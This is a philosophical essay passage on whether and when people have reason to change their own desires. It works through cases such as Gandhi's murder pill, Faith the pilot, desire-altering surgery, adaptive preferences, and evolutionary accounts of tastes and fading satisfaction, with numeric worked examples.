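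Alexander thinks it would be a pity to refuse what is almost free money, so he looks for a way for Gandhi to stop after five pills. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after "Schelling point", which he uses for an arbitrary point that gains special importance as a dividing line.

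The limit works only if the later Gandhi cares enough about the oath or the possessions. The pills weaken only his reluctance to murder, so he should respect a promise as much as before. The possessions are a less reliable safeguard. The historical Gandhi owned very little, and another 95 pills, each removing one percentage point of his reluctance, would bring him $95 million. He might happily let his friend burn anything worth less to him than that.

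The graded pill resembles the way people often give in to temptation. Alexander describes playing a computer game when he has work the next day and wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth slightly less sleep, and at ten past twelve, so do another ten. He does better if he decides early in the evening to stop at midnight and treats going past it as a decision to play all night. A smoker who has quit might likewise treat one cigarette at a party as a decision to start smoking again. A limit of none is easier for her to keep than a limit of five a week, because she is less likely to start arguing with herself about allowing one more.

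Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who binds himself more firmly. He is a socialist who will one day inherit large estates, and he wants to give them to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals as he gets older, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can cancel. She promises not to cancel it, even if he asks her to. Years later he does ask, and Parfit thinks she should keep her promise. The older man might well complain that he is being ruled by a younger self he no longer agrees with.

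### Giving past and future desires some weight

Pettigrew takes complaints like the older nobleman's seriously. He thinks of a person as a collective of selves, one for each time of life, with the present self in charge for now. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short account of his theory, he explains that the present self owes future selves some weight in its decisions because those decisions affect them. It may also owe past selves some weight if it benefits from sacrifices they made.

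The present self compares two options by using its own beliefs about what will happen and taking a weighted average of how much the past, present and future selves would value each outcome. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She has never much valued the conformity of police work, but she knows that police training tends to make people value it more. Her past and present selves value a police career at 2, but the self she would become in the police would value it at 18. All her selves would value conservation at 6.

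If she gives her future self in the police a weight of w, that career scores 2(1 − w) + 18w, which is more than 6 if w is above 1/4. With weights of a third each, the police career scores about 7.3 and she should join. With a weight of 1/5 for her future self in the police, it scores 5.2 and she should choose conservation.

Pettigrew doesn't think people must weight all their selves equally. If they had to, it could be right for someone in an oppressive society to train herself to like the oppression, even when she might have reduced it. He suggests that it is often reasonable to give more weight to selves whose values are closer to our present values, and that we might give none to a self with morally impermissible values. Otherwise he leaves the choice of weights largely to the person.

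Under this theory, whether Gandhi should take the pill depends on how much weight each of his two selves gets. Suppose he rates a life as a murderer at −100 and his present life at 10, but would rate the murderer's life at 200 after taking the pill. If his present and murderous selves have equal weight, the pill scores (−100 + 200) / 2 = 50, and he should take it. If the murderous self has a weight of only 1/4, the pill scores −75 + 50 = −25, and he should refuse.

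Any fixed weight above zero would still let the future Gandhi's desires outweigh his present ones if he enjoyed killing enough. Pettigrew's answer to a similar problem is to give a future self less weight the further its values are from the present self's. This protects Gandhi if the weight shrinks fast enough. Giving the murderous self no weight would be safer, but that relies on a judgement that murder is wrong, which does not come from averaging anyone's desires.

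That judgement matters because giving less weight to selves with different values keeps bad or childish desires from improving, as well as keeping good ones from being corrupted. If the contented murderer gives more weight to selves with values like his own, he will care little about the kinder man he could become, and will probably still refuse the cure. The girl who wants ponies will likewise give little weight to the chemist she might become, who is so unlike her.

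The method also needs a common scale, so that 18 for the later Aneri means the same as 18 would for her now. Its result can also depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie, knowing that his feelings about having an introverted or an extroverted daughter would shift as he learned which she was. Adopting wins by 2 to 1 if he lists the outcomes as adopting her or not, but it scores 0 and loses if he lists the introverted and extroverted Sophies separately. He thinks he can solve this problem, but the problem makes the exact totals hard to trust.

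The theory seems most useful when a person can expect her values to change whatever she does. Suppose D is 9 and Ruth's desire to smoke counts in the decision, so her present desires favour smoking by 9 to 7. At sixty, with damaged lungs, she would rate a life of smoking at −1 and a life without it still at 7. The pill then scores higher if she gives her older self a weight, w, of more than 1/5, since 9(1 − w) − w is less than 7. Ruth has better reason to listen to her older self than Gandhi has to listen to his, because she would come to regret smoking without taking a pill, whereas Gandhi would approve of killing only because his pill gave him a taste for it.

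## The pilot offered a pill in place of becoming an astronaut

Gandhi judged his pill by the desires he had before taking it. People can also judge a change by the desires they would have after it, and choose whatever would leave them with the most satisfied desires. Dale Dorsey's case of Faith shows why choosing that way is troubling. Faith is an Air Force pilot who can either take the last tests to become an astronaut or swallow a pill that would make her prefer her present job.

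### Why the desire theory is indifferent

In *Hidden Desires*, Xiang Yu assumes for simplicity that Faith would certainly pass the tests and that she currently has no desire to be a pilot. The pill would replace her desire to be an astronaut with an equally strong desire to be a pilot, which her current job would satisfy. If each desire has a strength of 10, becoming an astronaut and taking the pill both score 10. According to the simple desire-satisfaction theory, she would be equally well off either way, so she seems to have no prudential reason to prefer one to the other.

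Dorsey (2018), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, notes that many people find this kind of neutrality absurd. He thinks Faith's own interest requires her to become an astronaut. In real life, people might be wary of changing their desires because it is hard and may fail, but this pill is easy to take and certain to work. Counting only Faith's informed desires wouldn't help, because the pill could change those too.

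If there is any chance that Faith will fail the tests and she must choose now, the theory is no longer neutral and implies that she should take the pill. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing, and failure would leave her with a frustrated desire of strength 10. Taking the tests has an expected score of (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 10) = 8, while the pill scores 10. This is even harder to accept than neutrality, because almost any ambition can fail.

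### Whether there can be a reason to change a desire

Dorsey agrees that Faith would be equally well off either way, but denies that prudential reasons depend on her total well-being. He argues that at any time a person has a prudential ordering, which is a list of things that would be good for her. If the desire theory is true, the list contains the things she wants, ranked by how strongly she wants them. A prudential reason is a reason to get something on the list. Faith's list includes being an astronaut but not being a pilot. Taking the pill would add being a pilot, but Dorsey thinks a benefit can't justify an action if it counts as a benefit only if she performs that action.

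Gandhi's rule was to consider only present desires. Dorsey also counts what a person wanted in the past and will want in the future, provided those desires do not depend on the choice she is making. So if Faith will want a quiet life at sixty whatever she does now, she already has some reason to prepare for it.

Dorsey concludes that there is never a prudential reason to change what is on the list. He calls such changes "aprudent", meaning that prudential reasons count neither for nor against them. So strictly speaking, Faith would not act imprudently by swallowing the pill, but she would make a mistake by passing up the chance to become an astronaut.

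Yu objects that people sometimes do have prudential reasons to change their desires. In one of Yu's examples, a woman wants to be a violinist but has no musical talent. If she pursues music, she will struggle to earn a living and have very low self-esteem. She is also a gifted engineer and would be happy in that career. In another example, a man strongly wants to be taller but cannot change his height. If this desire has a strength of 6, it takes 6 from his score for as long as he has it. If he came to want to be exactly as tall as he is, that desire would add 6 instead. It seems prudent for both of them to change what they want if they can.

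The violinist is the less convincing example. She presumably already wants money and self-respect, which engineering would give her, so Dorsey can explain why she should choose it. The man who wants to be taller would gain nothing else he wants by changing his desire, unless he also wants peace of mind. Dorsey allows that a combination of a preference and its object can be good for someone who prefers that combination, so he might say the man should change if he would prefer to be content with his height. But if the man has never considered this and only wishes he were taller, Dorsey has to say the man has no prudential reason to change, which is hard to believe.

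### Accepting that Faith could take the pill

In *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change...*, Heathwood (2024) accepts the conclusion that Dorsey finds absurd. He admits that it feels wrong for Faith to take the pill, but he thinks this feeling comes from three details of the story. First, most people dislike the idea of letting a drug decide their career. Second, Faith's ambition is an old one, and some philosophers believe that satisfying even past desires benefits a person. Third, becoming an astronaut looks like a greater achievement than remaining a pilot, but a theory that bases well-being only on desires can't take that into account.

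To remove the first of these influences, Heathwood supposes that there is no pill. In this version, Faith already knows all the relevant facts, but she would come to prefer her present job if she thought about the decision a little longer. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that she should stop thinking and become an astronaut while she still wants to.

Heathwood then removes the other two. A man called Riesen has to paint his house white or grey. He prefers white but would prefer grey if he thought about it longer, and he will always be glad of whichever colour he chooses. It would be odd to insist that he has more reason to choose white now.

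The length of time Faith has had her ambition does seem to be a poor reason for her to act on it. Heathwood describes someone who has wanted all his life to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but who comes to want easy listening a week beforehand. A friend choosing the music would do better to play easy listening, even though he wanted rock and roll for decades. Richard Brandt once defended the desire theory, but came to think it had no satisfactory way of dealing with such changes.

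Heathwood's last case is the hardest for Dorsey. Steven lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where the weather is cold, and will stay there for the rest of his life. He has severe depression, which either of two drugs would cure. Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and drug W warm weather. He doesn't care now about the weather or about whether he will like it later. He should clearly choose drug C, but the benefit of liking the cold depends on his taking that drug, so Dorsey apparently can't count the benefit as a reason to take it.

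Steven's case shows that a desire someone does not yet have can sometimes give him a reason to act. But it doesn't follow that such a desire should count as much as one he already has. Someone might hold that people should start with the desires that don't depend on their choice, and use new desires only to decide between options that would otherwise be equally good. By this rule, Steven should take drug C and Faith should still become an astronaut. Riesen would also have to choose white, but that seems a minor drawback when so little is at stake.

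### Desires that the story leaves out

Yu tries to keep the link between prudential reasons and well-being while explaining why Faith should refuse the pill. He argues that readers attribute desires to Faith that the story doesn't mention. A lifelong Boston Red Sox fan usually wants to remain one because supporting the team is part of who she is, and Faith probably feels the same about a long-held career ambition. People also tend to be uneasy about changing their minds artificially, and they want meaningful lives. A woman who works towards a goal for years and then drops it at the last minute for no apparent reason has less to be proud of than one who achieves it.

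Any one of these hidden desires would break the tie. Suppose Faith has a desire of strength 3 to keep her ambition. Becoming an astronaut satisfies it, and taking the pill frustrates it. Yu also considers a pill that would give Faith a new desire to have lost her ambition. The result then depends on how strong the new desire is.

| Version of the case | Becoming an astronaut | Taking the pill |
|---|---|---|
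| No hidden desire | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden desire of strength 3 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Same, with an opposite desire of strength 3 from the pill | 13 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| Same, with an opposite desire of strength 6 | 13 | 7 + 6 = 13 |
| Same, with an opposite desire of strength 9 | 13 | 7 + 9 = 16 |

When the new desire is twice as strong as the hidden one, Yu accepts that Faith would be equally well off either way. He suggests that self-respect might still give her a reason to take her existing commitments seriously, though not a prudential one. But if the new desire has a strength of 9, his reasoning implies that she would be better off taking the pill.

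Yu's scoring also assumes that the hidden desire survives the pill and stays frustrated. The philosopher Voorhoeve points out that people can also change their preferences about which preferences it is good for them to have. A more thorough pill could replace the hidden desire with an equally strong one that would be satisfied. Both options would then score 13 if we count only the desires Faith still has at the time. Yu could reply that taking the pill would frustrate the desire Faith had when she took it, but that frustration might last only a few minutes.

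If Faith had no hidden desires at all, Yu thinks she should be neutral. He compares her to a small child who wants chocolate ice cream but could swap this desire for an equally strong desire for vanilla, and then get vanilla. It doesn't matter which flavour the child ends up wanting. He suspects that if Faith's case still seems different, it is because readers can't really imagine her without hidden desires.

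But the comparison leaves out another possible difference. The child probably wants chocolate only for as long as the desire lasts, as a thirsty man wants water. Faith may want to go into space even if she later stops wanting to, as the young Parfit wanted to be a poet. She could feel this way without having any view about her own desires. If Faith's ambition is like this, it gives her a reason to refuse the pill even if she has no hidden desire.

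### Surgery that makes people want whatever happens

Judging a change by the desires that follow it favours desires that are easy to satisfy. For example, it would be better to acquire a desire to take up woodworking than a desire to go to Mars. In *The Desire Machine*, the philosopher Paul Forrester points out that the best desires would then be those already satisfied. He imagines a machine that performs minor brain surgery on people so that they want whatever actually happens.

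On the morning when Nora got her tea but missed her train, she scored 2 − 5 = −3. After the surgery, she would want to have missed the train. If she wanted this as much as she had wanted to catch it, she would score 2 + 5 = 7 for the same morning. She would also have no reason to run for the next train. Forrester expects that people who had the surgery would stop trying to change anything and become lethargic, and he thinks the surgery would clearly be bad for them.

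The philosopher Robert Nozick had earlier imagined an experience machine, which would simulate any experience people wanted. A desire theorist can say that people should refuse it because what they want would not really happen. That explanation does not apply to the surgery, because people who had it would really get what they wanted.

A desire theorist might reply that these people no longer have desires. If a desire is a disposition to bring something about, as the action-based theory holds, people who never try to do anything may not want anything. But theories that define desire by pleasure or attention more easily allow that they have desires. Surgeons could also perform a milder operation that left Nora with enough energy to run her life and made her want most of what happened in it.

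Another possible reply is that changing someone's desires is rational only if it makes those desires more coherent. A person's desires are incoherent if, for instance, she wants something and also wants its opposite, wants something she knows is impossible, or wants something she wishes she didn't want. The surgery would replace people's desires instead of making their existing ones more coherent, so this standard would give them a reason to refuse it.

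Forrester doubts that coherence can do this. People make their beliefs more coherent partly by adjusting them to what they observe, but it is unclear what would play that role for desires. Dorsey once suggested using people's judgements of lives they have lived. But each person has lived only one life, and someone who had undergone the surgery would judge her life excellent.

The standard also rules out some good changes and permits some bad ones. An adult's desires are too different from those she had at five to be a more coherent version of them, but she was not irrational to grow up. Someone with no desires is perfectly coherent, though most of us think it would be better for him to have some. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. Larry could not use coherence to decide what to do either, because he could resolve his conflict by losing his attraction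 to men or by ceasing to reject it.

Even if the coherence standard showed that people should refuse the surgery, it would not show that the surgery would make their lives worse. People would then have a prudential duty to refuse something that would make them better off. Dorsey accepts a similar gap between prudence and well-being, but Forrester thinks a good answer should avoid it.

### Desires that fit their objects

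Forrester therefore proposes a standard outside the person's own desires. Fear is fitting if its object could harm the person, and a belief is fitting if it is true. He argues that to desire something is to represent it as good, so a desire is fitting to the extent that its object is worth wanting. Satisfying a more fitting desire adds more to a person's well-being.

Suppose fittingness runs from 0 to 1. A woman's desire for her friend's recovery has a strength of 6 and a fittingness of 0.9, so it adds 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 if he recovers. If she had the surgery during a famine, she would want the famine to happen. This desire might have a strength of 6 but a fittingness of 0.05, so it would add 0.3. Forrester concludes that people who had the surgery would be worse off, because they would have more satisfied desires but many of those desires would be unfitting.

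That conclusion depends on the numbers. Many things happen in the world, and the woman would want all of them. Twenty satisfied desires worth 0.3 each add 6, which is more than her friend's recovery adds. Forrester deliberately leaves open whether satisfying an unfitting desire does people some good. Unless satisfying such desires adds nothing, or adds less and less as they accumulate, enough of them could still make the surgery worthwhile.

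The proposal also requires desire theorists to give up part of what attracted them to their theory, the hope of explaining a person's good entirely by what that person wants. If fittingness matters, a man who loves collecting beer mats may benefit less from his collection than the strength of his desire suggests. Beer mats may not deserve so much enthusiasm, though he could reasonably ask who is entitled to decide that.

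Forrester replies that the standard need not be the same for everyone. Wanting dog food is fitting for his dog but not for him. He thinks desire theorists should accept this much objectivity if it lets them reject the surgery. But such a standard would still not settle Faith's case. If wanting to be a pilot is as fitting for her as wanting to be an astronaut, the scores are equal again. If astronauts have the more worthwhile career, the theory is using the consideration that Heathwood excluded.

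### New desires that are always satisfied

Parfit's example of an addictive drug poses the same problem without changing your other desires. The drug would give you a strong desire every morning, which you could always satisfy. Suppose this desire has a strength of 8 and your regret at being addicted has a strength of 3. You would gain 8 − 3 = 5 a day, or 1,825 a year. A theory that adds up satisfied desires therefore implies that Parfit would benefit you by injecting you.

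Heathwood's distinction between the two senses of "want" may help if you are merely disposed to take the drug and do not find it attractive. But we can easily imagine a drug that you do find attractive every morning.

Another solution is to ask which whole life you would prefer, and most people would presumably prefer one without the addiction. Philosophers call this the global desire theory. Plant (2025) argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that it is indistinguishable from the view that a life goes well if the person living it is satisfied with it. He adds that, unlike other desire theories, the global theory lets individuals decide what makes their lives go well. The theory gives a plausible answer about Parfit's drug, because even after the injections began you would still prefer not to be addicted. But some pills could change which whole life a person prefers, and then we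 would again have to decide whether to use the preference from before or after the pill.

The philosopher Christoph Fehige holds a more radical view, called antifrustrationism, that a frustrated desire is bad but a satisfied one is no better than not having the desire. By this standard, the morning injections add 0 and your regret subtracts 3, so you should refuse. The Effective Altruism Forum post *conditional interests asymmetries and ea priorities* argues for a similar view on the grounds that interests give us reasons to satisfy them, not to create them.

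Antifrustrationism also gives the right answer about Steven. If he took drug W, he would spend the rest of his life wanting warmer weather, whereas drug C would leave him with no such frustration. But the view doesn't support some people's judgment that Faith should refuse the pill. Becoming an astronaut would satisfy her ambition and taking the pill would remove it. Neither choice would leave her with a frustrated desire, so the two are again equal.

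The view also seems to give too little weight to the good things in life. It implies that a pill removing all of Faith's desires would be as good for her as getting everything she had ever wanted, and that Forrester's surgery would be at least as good for people as the best ordinary life.

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a pill that is more troubling than Faith's because the person who takes it would be better off over his whole life, not just equally well off. Suppose a man loves his spouse Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove these attachments and leave him wanting only casual sex, religious sermons, mindless work and television.

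Suppose his present life scores 60 and his life after the pill would score 80. If he has a hidden desire of strength 8 to keep his attachments, his present life scores 68 and his life after the pill scores 72, so Yu's reasoning still favours taking it. A global theory would also favour taking it if we judged by the preferences he would have afterwards. Even antifrustrationism might favour it, because people with simple tastes may be frustrated less often.

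John Rawls objected that theories of this kind treat people as "bare persons", who would give up any attachment for a more satisfying life. The man wants to be with Sam and wants Sam to do well, and losing those desires would give him neither. He does not love Sam as a way of having satisfied desires. If he did, he should be equally happy to replace Sam with anything that would satisfy him as much.

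Dorsey's objection to letting an action justify itself is persuasive here. The man will have the desires that favour the pill only if he takes it, so by refusing he doesn't neglect anything that he wants or ever will want. But if he already cares more about being satisfied than about Sam and everyone else he loves, his present desires favour the pill and the objection doesn't apply.

### The fox and the grapes

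People also change their desires without pills. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable. He wrote about adaptive preferences, which people form when they can't satisfy the desires they had before.

The fox seems to have made a mistake, but the man who wants to be taller would be wise to stop wanting it. One difference is that the fox has persuaded himself of something false about the grapes, while the man can give up his desire without deciding that tall people are unhappy. Another is that the fox's situation might change. If the grapes fell to the ground the next day, he would leave them there, whereas the man won't miss a chance to grow because he stopped wanting to.

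It also matters why a desire is impossible to satisfy. Suppose a young woman's family won't let her go to university, and after a few years she no longer wants to go. She may be less unhappy, but her family could have given her what she wanted, and she may now be less likely to ask for it. One way to find out what she has lost is to offer her a place. If she takes it gladly, she had only stopped hoping. If she refuses because she has come to believe that women can't do academic work, she has lost something important and may not know it. But if she has found work she loves and understands what the university could offer her, it would be presumptuous to treat her contentment as a sign that something is wrong.

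A person may also change a desire deliberately, which the fox never does. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who is too easily distracted at work and wishes that he wanted to work. He conditions himself until he wants to, and many people would say the new desire is authentically his. But a deliberate change can still be unwise, as it would be if Arneson's man chose to take the pill.

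Some impossible desires matter so little that objecting to losing them seems fussy. The philosopher David Sobel suggested a case to Dorsey in which a person with an unachievable whim could take a pill to want something achievable instead. Dorsey replied that well-being might give the person a very weak reason to take it, and that a desire she would so readily exchange may not represent her values. He was more reluctant to say this about preferences that people care about deeply.

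But people can have good reason to give up a desire they care about deeply. Suppose Faith takes the tests and the doctors discover a permanent heart condition that rules out spaceflight. If her ambition keeps its strength of 10, it lowers her score by 10, and the pill would let her enjoy the job she still has. She could take the pill without pretending that space was never worth visiting. If she failed only because she had a fever that day, and could try again next year, taking the pill would be more like the fox's mistake.

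She would do best to take the tests first and keep the pill in case she fails. If she has a 90% chance of passing and a hidden desire of strength 3 to keep her ambition, this plan has an expected score of (0.9 × 13) + (0.1 × 7) = 12.4, ignoring the time between failing and taking the pill. Taking the pill now scores 7. If she fails, she might wait a few months before taking it, because people tend to overestimate how long a disappointment will last.

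## The taste for sugar and the evolution of desire

Faith probably came to want to go into space after years of flying. People don't need that kind of experience to want sugar, since newborn babies already prefer sweet water to plain. The usual explanation is that food was often scarce for most of human history, so people who ate all the ripe fruit, honey and fat they could find were more likely to survive the next shortage and have children. Their descendants still have the taste, but shops now sell sugar and fat cheaply all year round, and eating a lot of them contributes to obesity, diabetes and tooth decay.

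Omar is close to developing diabetes. He eats a packet of biscuits most evenings and wishes he didn't want them. After reading about the evolution of taste, he decides that his craving is a leftover from the Stone Age and that he may as well take a pill to remove it. His sister thinks that such an old taste must be part of human nature and that he should keep it. Both assume that the origin of a desire shows what a person should do about it.

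Biologists and economists can try to explain why people have the desires they do. Omar could accept the whole evolutionary explanation and still not know whether it gives him a reason to keep his craving or to lose it, because that is a question in ethics.

### Why people want so many things

An organism's fitness is its expected contribution of descendants or gene copies to later generations. In natural selection, inherited traits that raise fitness become more common. It may therefore seem odd that people want food and sex for their own sake, rather than only as a means to having as many descendants as possible.

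In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky describes such creatures. They would have no interest in sex with contraception, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets hurt their chances of reproducing. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she took more from the family than she contributed, and would then kill herself. The creatures wouldn't starve for lack of an appetite, because they would know they had to eat to reproduce.

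Yudkowsky thinks a creature like this is possible in principle, and that evolutionary history explains why humans are different. Animals were learning from rewards long before any of them could reason about the distant future. Eating sugary food in autumn may help an animal store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. No animal could have worked that out, but one that enjoyed apples only had to learn how to get more of them. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already enjoyed.

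Replacing all those rewards with a single desire for descendants would have meant redesigning the brain, which selection can't do all at once. It would also have required knowledge that nobody had, since people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries, and biologists worked out many of the causes of reproductive success only in the past century. So humans ended up with what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", including desires for sugar, status, music and the company of their children.

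His account is informal, but economists have reached a similar conclusion with mathematical models. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, imagines someone who repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown odds, such as a forager choosing between two places to look for food. Each amount of food has some average effect on how many children she will have. If her utility function matches that effect, she can quickly learn to choose well by following a simple rule, without forming any beliefs about the odds. Robson also shows the converse, that any rule that works whatever the odds are must lead her to choose as if she had this utility function.

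She could instead try each place and count the children she has there, but she will have too few to learn much from them. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example in which each individual reproduces alone. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has the opposite odds. An individual who doesn't know these odds tries each option once, keeps whichever produced more offspring and tosses a coin if they tie. A wins the trial with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the options tie with probability 4/9. She therefore settles on A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and chooses wrongly a third of the time.

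An individual born preferring A never makes that mistake. She has an average of 5/3 offspring, compared with (2/3 × 5/3) + (1/3 × 4/3) = 14/9 for the one who experiments. The difference is small, but over ten generations it would give her about twice as many descendants. An inborn preference in effect gives each individual the benefit of her ancestors' experience.

Desires have an advantage over fixed responses, which would be cumbersome and would fail in new situations. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, points out that an animal with fixed responses would need a separate instruction for each pair of foods it might choose between, or N(N − 1)/2 instructions for N foods. For 100 foods that is 4,950 instructions, whereas an animal that always chose the food with the higher rating would need only 100 ratings.

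In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) describe this as a division of labour between natural selection and the individual. Fatty food has helped people survive for so long that selection could build in a desire for it. Its location varies from day to day, so individuals have to learn where to find it. People don't need to know why they want something. Rayo and Robson mention evidence that people prefer the smell of partners whose immune systems are compatible with theirs, although few people choosing a partner know much about immune systems.

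Robson compares desires to the scores in the chess program Deep Blue. The program couldn't calculate most games to the end, so it rated positions partly by the pieces left on the board. Its programmers gave a knight a high score because keeping one usually helps to win. If the rules changed so that knights became a liability, the program would keep protecting them until someone changed the scores. Omar's taste for sugar has similarly persisted even though the conditions that made it useful have changed.

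These models show one way that many separate desires could have evolved, but not that they did evolve this way. Vromen argues in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson overlooks other ideas in evolutionary theory that lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. People may rely more on specialised mechanisms and rough rules of thumb than on a general ability to compare everything by its utility. That would be another reason why human desires only roughly fit a utility function, and would make a single desire for descendants even less likely.

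### Why satisfaction fades

People often stop enjoying what they wanted soon after they get it. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, the economists Rayo and Becker (2005) suggest that this happens because feelings guide choices better if they fade. The loss of enjoyment therefore may not mean that the person never really wanted the thing. The published version (2007) describes happiness as a tool for ranking actions, which works best when it measures success in relative terms.

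In Rayo and Becker's model, a forager decides where to gather fruit. Luck also affects how much she brings home. Her happiness depends on the size of the harvest, and she goes wherever her expected happiness is highest. Her brain can't produce feelings above a maximum or below a minimum, and she can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. Rayo and Becker ask which relation between harvest and happiness would lead her to gather the most fruit.

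Suppose her happiness can range from 0 to 1 and she can't notice differences smaller than 0.05. The east valley yields 10 kilos on average and the west valley 9. Luck leaves the harvest unchanged with probability 3/9, adds or subtracts one kilo with probability 2/9 each, and adds or subtracts two kilos with probability 1/9 each.

If her happiness rises steadily from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 kilos, the expected scores are 0.10 in the east and 0.09 in the west. She can't notice the difference, so she may well go west. Suppose instead that she is completely happy with 10 kilos or more and completely unhappy with less. She reaches 10 kilos with probability 6/9 in the east and 3/9 in the west, so the expected scores are 0.67 and 0.33, and she can easily tell which valley is better.

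Then the climate improves, and the valleys yield 50 and 49 kilos. If she is still happy with anything over 10, she will be delighted in either valley and have no reason to prefer the east. She can tell the valleys apart again only if her standard rises to about 50.

| Average harvest, east and west | How happiness depends on the harvest | Expected happiness, east | Expected happiness, west |
|---|---|---|---|
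| 10 and 9 kilos | Rises steadily up to 100 kilos | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 and 9 kilos | 1 for at least 10 kilos, otherwise 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 50 and 49 kilos | 1 for at least 10 kilos, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 and 49 kilos | 1 for at least 50 kilos, otherwise 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Rayo and Becker prove that an all-or-nothing rule of this kind is best in their model. As the smallest difference she can notice shrinks towards zero, the dividing line approaches the harvest she should expect if she chooses as well as possible. Since that expectation changes with her circumstances, her standard should too. In the example, she is certain to be happy when the climate first improves, but once her standard has risen, her expected happiness returns to 0.67, its level when she had a fifth as much fruit.

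The model also explains why people compare themselves with others. If everyone brings home more than usual, the weather was probably good, so a forager's own harvest is weaker evidence of how well she chose. In one version, her standard is her own last harvest plus the change in her neighbours' average harvest. Suppose she gathered 10 kilos yesterday while her neighbours averaged 8, and today they average 12. Her standard is now 10 + (12 − 8) = 14, so she is disappointed with 13 kilos, even though she gathered three more than yesterday. If her neighbours average 12 again the next day, her standard is just her own last harvest of 13. Rayo and Becker suggest that a neighbour who has always been richer may therefore bother people less than one who has just overtaken them.

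People's feelings are not all or nothing. Rayo and Becker get a smoother curve relating feelings to outcomes if they assume that extreme feelings strain the body. Robson and Robalino discuss a model in which a person notices only which of several bands an outcome falls into. With ten bands, she makes the fewest mistakes in choosing between two options when an outcome is equally likely to fall into each band. Both options then fall into the same band a tenth of the time, and she guesses wrongly in half of those cases, so her error rate is 5%. In a simulation where outcomes permanently improved, average satisfaction rose sharply and then fell back to its original level as the bands adjusted.

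The evidence from real people is more mixed. Robson and Robalino cite a study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, who found that students in Michigan and Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with their lives, although the Michigan students expected people in Los Angeles to be happier. But the psychologist Richard Lucas and his colleagues followed thousands of Germans for years and found that people who had lost their jobs were still less satisfied, on average, after finding new ones. The model fits pleasure in steady success better than it fits some kinds of loss.

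If this is even roughly right, a pleasure's fading is weak evidence that the desire was a mistake. A woman who moves to a house by the sea and hardly notices the view a year later may still have good reason to live there. She may walk more, see more of her friends and refuse any offer to move back. But if she moved only because she expected the view to thrill her every morning, her desire rested on a mistake.

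### Whether the origin of a desire counts against it

The taste for sugar spread because it led people to food that gave them energy. Sweetness is "for" finding energy only in that sense, because natural selection involves no planning. Omar's sister says that the taste has a purpose, which is to make people eat food that keeps them alive. But Omar wouldn't be disobeying anyone if he took his pill, just as a woman who uses contraception isn't disobeying anyone.

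Deep Blue's scores were useful only for winning, so it would have been sensible to adjust them whenever they stopped helping it win. It doesn't follow that people should adjust their desires to produce as many grandchildren as possible, because the programmers wanted Deep Blue to win, while nobody gave people their desires in order to increase the number of people. Leaving descendants is a good aim for someone who wants them or has some other reason to have them.

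The psychologist Keith Stanovich draws a different lesson in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). A gene can spread even if it harms the people who carry it, for example by giving them an appetite that helps them have children at 25 but ruins their health at 60. Stanovich thinks people should choose their own good when it conflicts with what spreads their genes. He is most suspicious of quick, automatic responses, such as the pull of sweet and fatty food, and recommends checking them against aims people have thought about. On Stanovich's view, Omar should resist his craving because it conflicts with his considered aims, and its origin helps explain the conflict.

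Some LessWrong contributors go further and give little weight to any inborn values. They point out that people fear death because ancestors who feared it left more descendants, and ask why anyone should adopt survival as an aim for that reason. They are right that this is a poor reason, but people can value survival because they want to finish a book or see their children grow up, and the evolutionary explanation doesn't count against those reasons.

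Rejecting desires just because they evolved is also hard to justify. To decide which ones to reject, people have to use other attitudes, such as a dislike of inconsistency or a concern for strangers, and those attitudes depend on evolved brains too. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a desire, it would also discredit the attitudes used to judge it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point at the end of his essay. He says people find the single-minded pursuit of descendants dull because they evolved a taste for novelty and complexity, and he sees nothing wrong with relying on that taste.

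Stanovich responds to the difficulty by proposing that people examine their attitudes a few at a time. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's picture of sailors who must repair their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Omar can use his concern for his health to judge his taste for sugar, and on another day ask whether he worries about his health too much. He can't judge all of his attitudes at once, but he doesn't need to in order to decide whether to eat biscuits.

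A desire's origin can still be useful evidence, as Larry's upbringing was. Omar's craving evolved because sweet food used to help people survive. Knowing this gives him reason to check whether sweet food still helps him, and it doesn't. The same check may support keeping a desire. A fear of heights also evolved because it helped people survive, and falling off a cliff is still just as dangerous.

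### What further evolution would favour

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that human values are likely to become much simpler. People now have a jumble of habits and desires that worked well enough where their ancestors lived. He thinks that in a varied and changing world, someone who knew she valued descendants would be better at working out how to have more of them than someone guided by the jumble. So with enough further selection, people would come to value descendants directly. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

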